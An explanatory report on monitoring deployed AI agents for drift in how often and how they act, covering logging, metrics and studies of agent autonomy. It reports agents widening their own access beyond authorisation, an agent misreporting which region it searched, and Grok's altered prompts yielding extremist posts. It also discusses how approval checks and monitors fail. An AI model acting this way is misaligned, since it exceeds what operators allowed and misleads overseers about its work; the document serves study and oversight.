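# Monitoring deployed AI systems for changes in how often they act and what they do

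## What changes in a deployed AI system, and why

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring what it does after release. Companies and public bodies now let such systems pay claims, close support tickets and edit files without a person approving each step. A system that behaved acceptably in its first month may behave differently in its sixth because its users, settings or underlying model have changed. Methods for detecting such changes are still new. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that good practice and a common vocabulary were still developing. It lists detecting drift among the barriers that practitioners face.

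An autonomous action is an action or decision that takes effect without a person approving it first. For example, an online retailer might use an AI agent to handle refunds. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to work towards a goal. The retailer is the operator, meaning that it runs the system in its own work and writes the agent's instructions. A vendor supplies the model and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and default settings. The agent receives 1,000 refund cases a day. It can look up an order, read the returns policy, pay up to $200, refuse a claim, or pass the case to an employee. It settles 600 cases by itself and passes on the other 400. Refusals count as autonomous actions, as payments do, because they reach the customer without an employee seeing them.

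Activity volume is how often the system acts autonomously, counted against the number of occasions on which it could have. For the refund agent that is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Activity pattern is the mix, order and targets of the actions. Suppose that the 600 settled cases normally consist of 420 full refunds, 120 partial refunds and 60 refusals. Volume and pattern can then move separately:

| Situation | Cases | Settled without approval | Activity volume | Full refunds / partial refunds / refusals |
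|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 420 / 120 / 60 |
| Busier day | 1,500 | 900 | 60% | 630 / 180 / 90 |
| Fewer cases passed on | 1,000 | 750 | 75% | 525 / 150 / 75 |
| More refusals | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 300 / 120 / 180 |

On the busier day the agent settles 50% more cases but is no more autonomous than before. When it passes on fewer cases, volume rises while the proportions stay at 70, 20 and 10%. Anyone who watched only the count of settled cases would miss the change in the last row, where the agent turns away three times as many customers. An agent that starts paying before it looks up the order could produce the same count and mix as on a normal day.

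Drift is a lasting change in the volume or pattern of activity compared with a baseline, the period or data set that defines normal activity. It may be sudden or gradual, harmful or harmless. A single afternoon of unusual activity is not drift, so the changes in the third and fourth rows would count only if they persisted.

In research on agents, "drift" can also describe something that happens within a single task. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, define authorization drift as an agent widening its own access in pursuit of the user's goal, with no outside instruction to do so. In their example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email goes through private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. They ran 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. The more capable models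 exceeded their authorisation in 43 to 61% of runs. Because the tasks were designed to tempt the agent, those rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The rates were also very stable, with a standard deviation below two percentage points for every model when the runs were repeated. An agent that steadily oversteps in half its tasks is behaving badly but has not drifted from its baseline. It would have drifted if the share had climbed to two thirds over a quarter and stayed there. Overstepping can be found by checking the agent's actions against a rule about what it may do, but finding a change from baseline requires a record of its past actions.

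### Where a change can start

**Cases and users.** Suppose half of the retailer's 1,000 daily cases are simple and half are disputed, and the agent settles 90% of the simple ones and 30% of the disputed ones. It therefore settles 450 plus 150, the usual 600. Then a new courier starts losing parcels, and disputed cases rise to 700 a day while simple ones fall to 300. The agent treats each kind as before but now settles 270 plus 210, or 480, so its activity volume drops from 60% to 48%. Users also adapt to the system. Customers may learn that the word "damaged" gets a quick payment and use it more. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called this sort of change "interpretive drift" and asked how anyone was supposed to document it.

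**The operator may change the system's instructions, tools or permissions.** If a retailer raises its agent's payment limit from $200 to $300, the agent will settle cases that it used to pass on. A seasonal line such as "be generous before Christmas" has the same effect, and may still be in the instructions in March. These changes should be the easiest to explain, because the operator made them, but only if someone recorded the date.

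**Stored memory** can cause drift even when nobody has edited anything. Some agents keep notes from one session to the next. During a postal strike, the refund agent might record that late parcels deserve a full refund, and keep applying that note after the strike ends. There is little reason to expect the agent to correct itself. Every model scored well below 60% overall on *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents can tell that their memories are out of date.

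Changes to the harness and its defaults can change what a system does. A harness may cap the number of steps an agent takes before it stops and hands the case to a person. If an update halves the cap, long cases will start going to employees, even though the model and its instructions are the same as the week before. Users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had to deal with changes by the vendor in 2026. The harness may also include a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. If the vendor writes it, the operator may never see it.

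Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, shows how much a few lines in a system prompt can change a deployed system. Versions of Grok with altered system prompts reached users three times in 2025. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the employee hadn't asked anyone at the company for confirmation. X users found the instruction because xAI let them see its prompts, and the company removed it.

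The second change came in May and bypassed xAI's normal review. It directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users posted screenshots the same day, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025).

The July change seems to have been unintended. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that an update to code upstream of the chatbot brought back a set of deprecated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They stayed live for 16 hours. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* lists some of them, including orders to reflect the tone of the post and to reply "just like a human". Grok took its tone from extremist posts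 and praised Hitler. Reading the published prompts might not have revealed this change. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that one of the sentences xAI blamed was missing from the prompts' public history, which xAI was updating by hand, and he judged that process inadequate.

xAI was both vendor and operator here, so it could at least search its own code. It also had a very large audience, and output so strange that people photographed it. A vendor's instruction that made the refund agent slightly more accommodating would produce no screenshots, only some extra refunds each day.

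A vendor can change a deployed model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine its output. It can train the model further, for instance to block a newly discovered trick, store the weights at lower precision to save money (quantisation), or send requests to a lighter model when traffic peaks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists all of these as things a vendor might do without changing the model's name. The researchers queried 189 endpoints, the network addresses at which vendors serve particular models, every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The changes are only suspected because the method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and none of the vendors they asked confirmed a particular change, although one, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly.

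If further training made the refund agent's model more cautious about moving money, the agent would pass more cases to employees. An openly announced upgrade can change behaviour as much. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B completed 63% of runs and crossed an authorisation boundary in 17%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% and crossed one in 57%. A retailer that replaced a weaker model with a stronger one might therefore find that the agent handles refunds better but also reads more records that the work doesn't require.

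**The computing system.** The same weights can behave differently on other chips or under other inference software, the programs that run the model. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a comparison in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only this software changed. One cause was prefix caching, which saves computation by reusing calculations already done on the start of a prompt. The refund agent begins every case with the same long instructions, so a vendor would have good reason to turn caching on for it.

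### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Even when nothing in this list has changed, the same case can end differently on two occasions. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random with probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

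where $T$ is a setting called temperature. If only two tokens were in play, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would come up 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Where the two tokens begin "refund" and "escalate", the draw settles the case.

A system's output can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round off as they add, so the order in which a chip sums a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the total. Vendors process many customers' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the chip does these sums. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one ranks first. The same prompt can therefore produce one text when the server handles it alone and another when it shares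 a batch (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes most of this variation to the constantly changing load on vendors' servers. Operators cannot see that load, so the variation looks random to them.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a small reasoning model on mathematics problems under different computing configurations, with random sampling off. The outputs diverged at some point for over 90% of the examples in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format.

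Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, and the probabilities it returned fluctuated around a steady average. Monitoring can therefore distinguish such variation from drift, which would be a lasting shift in that average.

### Acting differently and being right

Agents amplify the variation, because each action affects the next. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks with simulated tools and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 runs. To compare the order of tools between two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from one. The average was 0.87, where 1 means identical. Agreement was lower, at 0.69, for the arguments, which are the details the agent fills in when it uses a tool,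 such as a date or a search phrase.

Differences in the choice and order of tools were significantly related to whether the agent got the task right, but differences in the arguments were not. When runs followed nearly the same sequence of tools, 90% were correct, compared with 61% when they did not. The study compares repeated runs of short tasks under fixed conditions, so it is indirect evidence about change over months. Still, it suggests that some changes in an agent's actions will not affect accuracy, and that a change in which tools it uses deserves more suspicion than a change in wording.

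Drift and a fall in accuracy are therefore separate findings. The refund agent might start asking for a photograph before paying for broken goods, yet reach the same correct decisions. Its activity pattern has drifted and customers wait longer, but checking its decisions against the returns policy would reveal no errors. Accuracy can also fall without drift. If the retailer cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the text the agent reads, the agent will behave as before and wrongly pay claims made between days 31 and 60.

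## Recording what the system does

To calculate the refund agent's activity volume of 60%, the retailer needs records of both the cases the agent decided and all the cases it received. A log of payments would cover the 540 refunds but leave out the 400 cases that the agent passed on. It would also leave out the 60 refusals if the agent refuses by writing to the customer without using a tool. The retailer therefore needs an entry for every case the agent receives and one for every tool call, which is a single request by the agent to use a tool.

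The entry below could record the call that refunds a customer for a broken blender. A session is one whole piece of work with an agent, and a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

| Field | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 November 2026, 14:02:31 UTC | When a change began, and what else happened then |
| Case number and type | 48213, damaged goods | Whether the agent changed or only its cases did |
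| Session, turn and call | Session 9107, turn 1, call 3 | The order of actions, and how long the agent works alone |
| Tool called | issue_refund | The mix of actions |
| Arguments | Order 55120, $84, "damaged" | The size and target of each action |
| Result | Paid | Whether the action took effect |
| Approval | None required | Activity volume |
| Interruption | None | Whether people step in more often than before |
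| Reversal | 19 November, by an employee | Whether people disagree with the agent more often |
| Model | Name requested, name returned | Whether a different model answered |
| Harness, instructions, tools | Versions 4.2, 31 and 12 | Which update came before the change |
| Memory | Notes 7 and 15 read | Whether a stored note influenced the decision |

The approval field needs at least three values, because "no approval required", "approved by a person" and "approved by an automatic rule" mean different things for autonomy. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard record for agents' actions. Its example record, for a payment, gives the outcome as "allowed", which doesn't show whether a person or a rule allowed it. The proposal was one person's draft and expired in October 2026 without becoming a standard.

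The reversal comes two days after the payment. CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, has published advice from practitioners who keep such records append-only, so software can add entries but never edit old ones. The retailer would therefore log the reversal as a new entry with the same case number. Recent cases will have fewer reversals than old ones because employees have had less time to find the mistakes. To compare them fairly, the retailer should count only reversals made within a fixed period after each decision, for example 14 days.

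*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives the agent, the model and the prompt separate version numbers in its example record. A version number helps only if someone changes it with every edit, whereas a hash, a short code that software computes from the text, changes automatically. If an employee added "be generous before Christmas" to the retailer's instructions without telling anyone, the hash would still show that the instructions had changed.

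Vispute and Kadam also want agents to record why they chose each action. The agent writes both these explanations and the account of what it did, so either may be wrong. In one error they describe, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. Their remedy is a second record that the agent cannot alter. One program copies every message between the agent and its tools, another logs each typed command before it runs, and a third tracks the files that the agent creates, changes or deletes. After the session, a script compares this record with the agent's own and scores the match from 0 to 1. The design still needs testing on varied workloads, but the principle is sound for monitoring drift, and an operator should count the calls that reached the tools rather than rely on the agent's reports.

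Missing entries can look like a fall in activity. CNCF's practitioners send records in the background so that a logging failure never stops the agent, and they accept losing some records when the logging service is down. In Sharif's proposal, each entry has a sequence number and a hash of the previous entry, so a gap in the numbers or a mismatched hash would at least show that something is missing.

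### What coding agents already log

For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues at the University of Washington collected logs from 43 developers' daily use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The logs run from September 2025 to June 2026 and contain 4,265 sessions and 432,510 tool calls.

Both agents save a log of every session by default. It contains the user's messages, the agent's visible replies, and each tool call with its arguments and result. It also records the time of each event, the number of tokens each model call used, the model's name, and the session's permission mode. Both agents encrypt the text of the model's reasoning.

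The event types that Zhu and colleagues list don't include a person's approval of an individual call, so they could look for approvals only indirectly. For most Codex calls, they had both the time from request to result and the execution time. The gap between the two was 0.13 seconds at the median but 10 seconds at the 99th percentile. They suspect that the long gaps come partly from commands waiting for approval, which might be human or automatic. An operator who wants to measure autonomy should log approvals directly rather than rely on such a guess.

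### Choosing what to count

Whether activity seems to have changed can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 cases a day and makes an average of three tool calls per case, and 540 of those 3,000 calls are payments. A harness update then makes it fetch the order, the delivery record and the customer's photograph separately, which doubles the total to 6,000 calls. Payments fall from 18% of tool calls to 9%, but the agent still pays in 54% of cases.

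The same thing happens when an operator compares or combines agents, because counting tool calls gives more weight to an agent that works in many small steps. In the TraceLab data, the choice of unit reverses the order of the two products:

| Unit | Total | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4,265 | 63% | 37% |
| Model calls | 357,161 | 39% | 61% |
| Tool calls | 432,510 | 33% | 67% |

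Codex made about 183 tool calls per session and Claude Code about 53. The developers may have given the two agents different work, but part of the gap comes from how the tools are designed. About 22% of Codex's calls went to write_stdin, which it often uses just to wait for an earlier command to finish. A company that moved its programmers from Claude Code to Codex might see tool calls triple without the agent doing any more work.

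Long sessions distort the count too. The median session had 25 tool calls and the average was 101. One session in a hundred had 1,438 or more, so the roughly 43 longest sessions produced at least 14% of all tool calls. If an operator reports the share of tool calls that delete something, a few developers with very long sessions can change that figure.

Turns, which Zhu and colleagues call requests, are less uneven but still vary widely, with a median of two tool calls and an average of 10.8. When a user sends a message while the agent is working, the message reaches the model along with the next tool result, and the researchers count that step as started by the tool. A count of steps started by users would therefore miss users who interrupted the agent to correct it.

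A session does not always correspond to one piece of work. A customer may come back the next day about the same blender, so one case spans two sessions, while a programmer may leave a session open for days and use it for dozens of unrelated jobs. For the refund agent, the case is the best unit for measuring activity volume because each case is one opportunity for the agent to act. Tool calls are better for studying the order of actions or counting a particular risky action. If every entry includes the identifiers for all these units, the retailer can recalculate its figures in another unit later.

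### Sorting actions into categories

The refund agent has a few narrow tools, so the name issue_refund is enough to identify a payment. Tool names are less informative for coding agents. In TraceLab, 47% of Claude Code's tool calls and 65% of Codex's went to a single tool that runs whatever command the agent writes. The same tool name appears in the log whether the command lists the files in a folder or deletes them all. To measure the activity pattern of such an agent, an operator has to look at the arguments and sort the calls into categories such as reading, editing, deleting and sending.

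Rules can label some of the system's actions by category. For example, a rule might label any command that begins with "rm", the standard command for removing files, as a deletion. Rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they fail when one line combines several commands or starts a script whose contents don't appear in the command. A language model can handle more of these cases. The operator gives it the tool's name, the arguments and a definition of each category, and it returns a label.

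Category definitions need to specify how to label an action that fits two categories. Sharif's draft has eight categories, including "tool" for tool calls and "payment" for payments. The example payment goes through a tool, and the draft labels it "tool", so someone who counted only the "payment" category would miss it.

To check a sorter, the operator can draw a random sample of actions and have two people label them without seeing the sorter's labels. If they often disagree, the category definitions are probably too vague for the sorter as well. The operator then calculates the sorter's error rate for each category, because overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a rare category.

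Suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions are really deletions. The sorter finds 45 of them, or 90%, and wrongly labels 19 of the other 950 as deletions, or 2%. It is right about 97.6% of the actions, but it reports 64 deletions where there were 50. In general, if $p$ is the true share of deletions, $s$ the share of real deletions that the sorter finds and $f$ the share of other actions that it mislabels as deletions, the reported share is

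$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

and the operator can recover the true share with

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the operator then switches to a new version of the sorter that finds the same 90% of deletions but mislabels 4% of other actions as deletions. The reported share of deletions rises from 6.4% to 8.3%, an increase of almost a third, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

The sorter has to stay fixed during a comparison, including its model, instructions and category definitions. If the operator replaces it, the new version should sort the baseline period's actions again so that both periods have the same errors. A sorter that runs on a vendor's model could change without warning, just as the agent could. The operator can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, or detect it by giving the sorter the same human-labelled actions every week and checking whether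 its answers change.

A fixed sorter can still become less accurate, because the agent may start to write commands unlike those in the original sample. People therefore need to label some recent commands from time to time, but the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes correct labels for deployed systems as often late, expensive or impossible to get.

### OpenTelemetry

An operator with several agents needs consistent names for the same things across their logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for records of software activity, has written conventions for generative AI. Each model call or tool call produces a span, which is a record with a start and end time, and the spans for one piece of work form a trace. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a question to the coding assistant Copilot produces one span for the agent and,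 beneath it, a span for each model call and tool call. Codex and Claude Code can also export data through OpenTelemetry.

The conventions cover much of the refund record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's version, the conversation, the model the operator requested and the model that generated the response. The two models can differ because a vendor may fill a request for "gpt-4" with a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". For tool calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for the tool's name, the arguments, the result and any error. It has no field for a person's approval, so the retailer would have to add one.

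Arguments and results are also not recorded by default because they may contain sensitive information. With the default settings, the retailer's log would show that the agent called issue_refund but not whether it paid $20 or $200, so the average refund could double without the log showing it.

These conventions were still unfinished in late 2026. OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development" and has moved them to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*), which had no official release as of 21 August, according to the software company TrueFoundry. Until the conventions are finished, field names can change. Greptime (2026) lists the changes by version; for example, version 1.37 renamed the field gen_ai.system to gen_ai.provider.name. Older software keeps using the old names unless the operator opts in to the new ones, so two agents in one company may log the same fact under different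 names.

For drift monitoring, a renamed field can be worse than a missing one. Fngi (2026) warns in *Day 29｜展望* that a dashboard that filters on a particular name can lose part of its data after an update without showing an error, so the chart would just show less activity. Fngi suggests converting all names to a single set before storing them and regularly checking that the dashboard still covers the data it should.

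Connecting a new agent framework to the conventions also takes considerable engineering time, as OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) acknowledges. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the result.

### What the vendor and the operator can each see

Even with common names, the facts about one refund are spread across different systems. The vendor's servers process the model's input and output, the payment company knows whether the money arrived, and the retailer's customer service software shows that an employee reversed the payment. Unless all three store the same case number, someone has to match the records by time and amount. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. A paper they cite adds that, when many agents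 run on different machines, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant.

The vendor knows when it changes the weights or the serving software. It can also compare behaviour across many customers, as Anthropic did in its study of agent autonomy. But it usually can't see what happened after the model's last message. A vendor would see the refund agent's request to pay $84, but not that an employee reversed the payment two days later.

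The operator, by contrast, can see approvals, reversals and its own edits, but has to infer what happens on the vendor's side. For example, the token counts in TraceLab show that GPT-5.4 mostly reused stored calculations for its own earlier output, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly processed that output again as new input. Zhu and colleagues could only offer a hypothesis about the server design behind this difference.

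Some vendors now share more. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers send traces from its platform to their own monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). But exports can't help an organisation monitor AI it doesn't know about. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops pointed out that employees also use AI services on personal devices, and none of that activity would reach the employer's logs.

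The workshops took place in April and May 2025 and drew about 200 outside experts, along with staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The review of published work began with 23 papers and grew as the researchers followed citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments by theme. This method can show what practitioners struggle with, but it can't show how many organisations have each problem. On drift, participants mostly asked questions, including how to tell when a model "becomes stale", how monitoring for drift should work when operators respond quickly to what they find, and whether anyone had set a baseline. They also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review.

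### Legal duties, privacy and retention

Some operators have to monitor their systems by law or government policy. Rao and colleagues point to the continuous monitoring requirements for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget. In the European Union, Articles 12, 26 and 72 of the AI Act cover logging and monitoring, and operators there need to check which of them apply to their systems and from what date. Following an international standard may not settle this, because one study cited by Rao and colleagues found that the ISO standards it assessed use "AI system" in a different sense from the Act.

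A detailed log is a privacy risk. The refund record could contain a customer's address, a photograph of their kitchen and a complaint that mentions an illness. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the full text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the trace. CNCF's practitioners remove passwords and personal data from tool results before logging them.

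Before publishing their data, Zhu and colleagues replaced the names of users and projects with stable pseudonyms and deleted the text of all messages, arguments and results, keeping only its length. Other researchers can still count the tool calls, but they can't tell which commands deleted files. Pseudonyms don't guarantee anonymity, since the time and details of an action may be enough to identify the person behind it.

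Retention limits also affect what an operator can compare. Sharif's draft recommends a 90-day reference period for normal behaviour, which is impossible if the operator deletes everything after 30 days. The retailer could delete the customers' messages early and keep the amount, the category and the version numbers for longer. But a new sorter can't relabel old actions once the original text is gone, so the retailer would need to keep a small, well-protected sample of those actions with their original text and human labels.

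## Measuring how often the system acts on its own

With an entry for every case and tool call, the retailer can measure its agent's independence in several ways. The main measure is activity volume, but the retailer needs others because activity volume can stay at 60% while the agent takes twice as many steps per case or stops asking customers for missing details. Each measure can also change for reasons unrelated to autonomy. The table uses invented figures for a day on which the agent's 1,000 cases take 1,200 turns.

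| Measure | Formula | Refund agent | What could move it with no change in autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous actions per case | Tool calls that run without a person's approval ÷ cases received | 3,000 ÷ 1,000 = 3 | A harness update splits one lookup into three calls |
| Share of cases settled without approval | Cases settled without approval ÷ cases received | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% | A new courier loses parcels, so more cases are complicated |
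| Time worked before stopping | Time the agent stops − time it starts, for each turn | Median of 40 seconds | The vendor's servers get faster |
| Interruption rate | Turns that a person cuts short ÷ all turns | 24 ÷ 1,200 = 2% | Slow servers make employees lose patience |
| Reversal rate | Decisions that a person reverses within 14 days ÷ decisions the agent made | 18 ÷ 600 = 3% | Employees have less time to check decisions |
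| Asking rate | Turns in which the agent stops to ask a question ÷ all turns | 180 ÷ 1,200 = 15% | The refund form starts to require an order number |

The number of actions also depends on who is giving the instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, but only about five when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Much of that gap comes from other differences between the sessions. Once the researchers controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up their five-point scale of expertise went with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from bottom to top, compared with 140% in the raw figures. The share of sessions spent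 fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, so a company's average could shift just because its programmers were doing different jobs.

A turn's duration is easy to compute but hard to interpret. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas* measures it from the user's request to the agent's last output. Any wait in between counts as work, so an employee who takes ten minutes to approve a command adds ten minutes to the turn. Faster models and helper agents that work in parallel shorten turns.

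*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes two measures of human intervention that depend on whether the agent finished the task. One is the total number of interventions on tasks that the agent completed successfully. The other is the share of all tasks that it completed with at most $k$ interventions each. For example, if an agent attempts ten tasks, completes five with no help, two with one intervention each and one with three, and fails the other two, the total is five interventions. The completion rate is 50% for $k = 0$, 70% for $k = 1$ and 80% with unlimited help. The completion rate is safer to track because failures can lower the total. If the agent had also failed the task that took three interventions, the total would have dropped from five to two, making a worse agent look more independent. Both measures require reliably judging whether each task succeeded,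 which is easier in a test than in live work.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports measurements of several of these quantities for the company's own products, using two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers had whole sessions from Claude Code, so they could time each turn and see who ended it. They also had data from the public API, through which customers' own software calls Anthropic's models. This data covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, so they studied each tool call by itself. Privacy rules kept them from inspecting the underlying data, and Claude classified it.

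The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anyone who watched only the median would have missed the change. An operator whose agents take 10,000 turns a day would have ten turns longer than 45 minutes, totaling at least seven and a half hours of work. A smaller operator can't use the 99.9th percentile. At 200 turns a day, only one turn every five days falls in the top thousandth, so the figure would change sharply with each unusual job. Such an operator could track the 95th percentile or count the turns longer than a fixed limit, such as 30 minutes.

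The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone should have produced a jump at each release, and suggests that regular users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks while the product itself improved. The argument that better models weren't the only cause is reasonable, but the data can't separate the other explanations.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic thinks this may be because Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The first explanation is plausible even if no individual changed how they worked. If the newcomers took as many turns as the existing users, and none of the newcomers' turns were long, the overall 99.9th percentile would fall to the existing users' 99.8th percentile.

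People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval, where no action needs manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users seldom need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

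That account fits the data, but the curves compare different people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was averaging about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before reaching that many sessions. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards manual approval.

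Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This drop is compatible with the rise in interruptions among experienced users, which was measured in a different group and per turn instead of per session. An operator who switched between those units mid-year could report a trend in either direction.

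A rising interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree with the agent more, because people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to Claude being slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% to users already having enough help to carry on alone.

The researchers also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In an outside study, *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted more often than the agent asked for clarification, in 4.5% of turns compared with about 3%. Different definitions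 may explain part of the disagreement. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a dedicated question tool, which would miss questions the agent asks in ordinary text at the end of its turn.

The distribution of turn lengths in that data has the same shape as Anthropic's, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. Baumann and colleagues also looked at what users wrote after the agent had finished. In roughly 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this about ten times as often as they interrupted it, so an operator who counts only interruptions will miss most user objections.

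Claude scored a random sample of 998,481 API tool calls for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores. Routine system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and 2.2. Few groups scored high on both scales, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests. A person seemed to be involved in some way in about 73% of calls, with 67% for complex work and 87% for the simplest tasks. Only 0.8% of calls seemed irreversible.

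Anthropic uses the scores to compare actions with one another, and an operator shouldn't conclude much from any single value. When the researchers checked Claude's labels, they found that it sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with human involvement are probably lower. The labels also miss some human involvement, because Anthropic can't see reviews that customers carry out in their own systems.

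Most of the other limits the researchers list concern coverage. All the traffic comes from one vendor over a few months, nearly half of the API calls are for software engineering, and sampling by tool call over-represents agents that take many small steps. The researchers can't tell live use from testing, and their system drops any group of actions with too few customers. An operator has far less data than Anthropic but can avoid several of these problems, because it knows which of its systems are live and who reviews their work.

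### What "approved" means in auto mode

The study treats a person's approval as a sign of human control, but people can approve without looking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent then has more autonomy in practice than its settings imply. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject the agent's proposals. To test whether reviewers notice errors, it also recommends inserting wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect. Heavy supervision may make approval less careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who thought monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand.

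Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It introduced a mode in which software makes most of those decisions. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations. The classifier first decides quickly whether to allow or block the action, and it reasons at more length only if the first decision is to block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

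In Anthropic's tests before the launch, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second figure matters more for safety but is much less certain, because it comes from only 52 cases.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment much like the test with planted proposals. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

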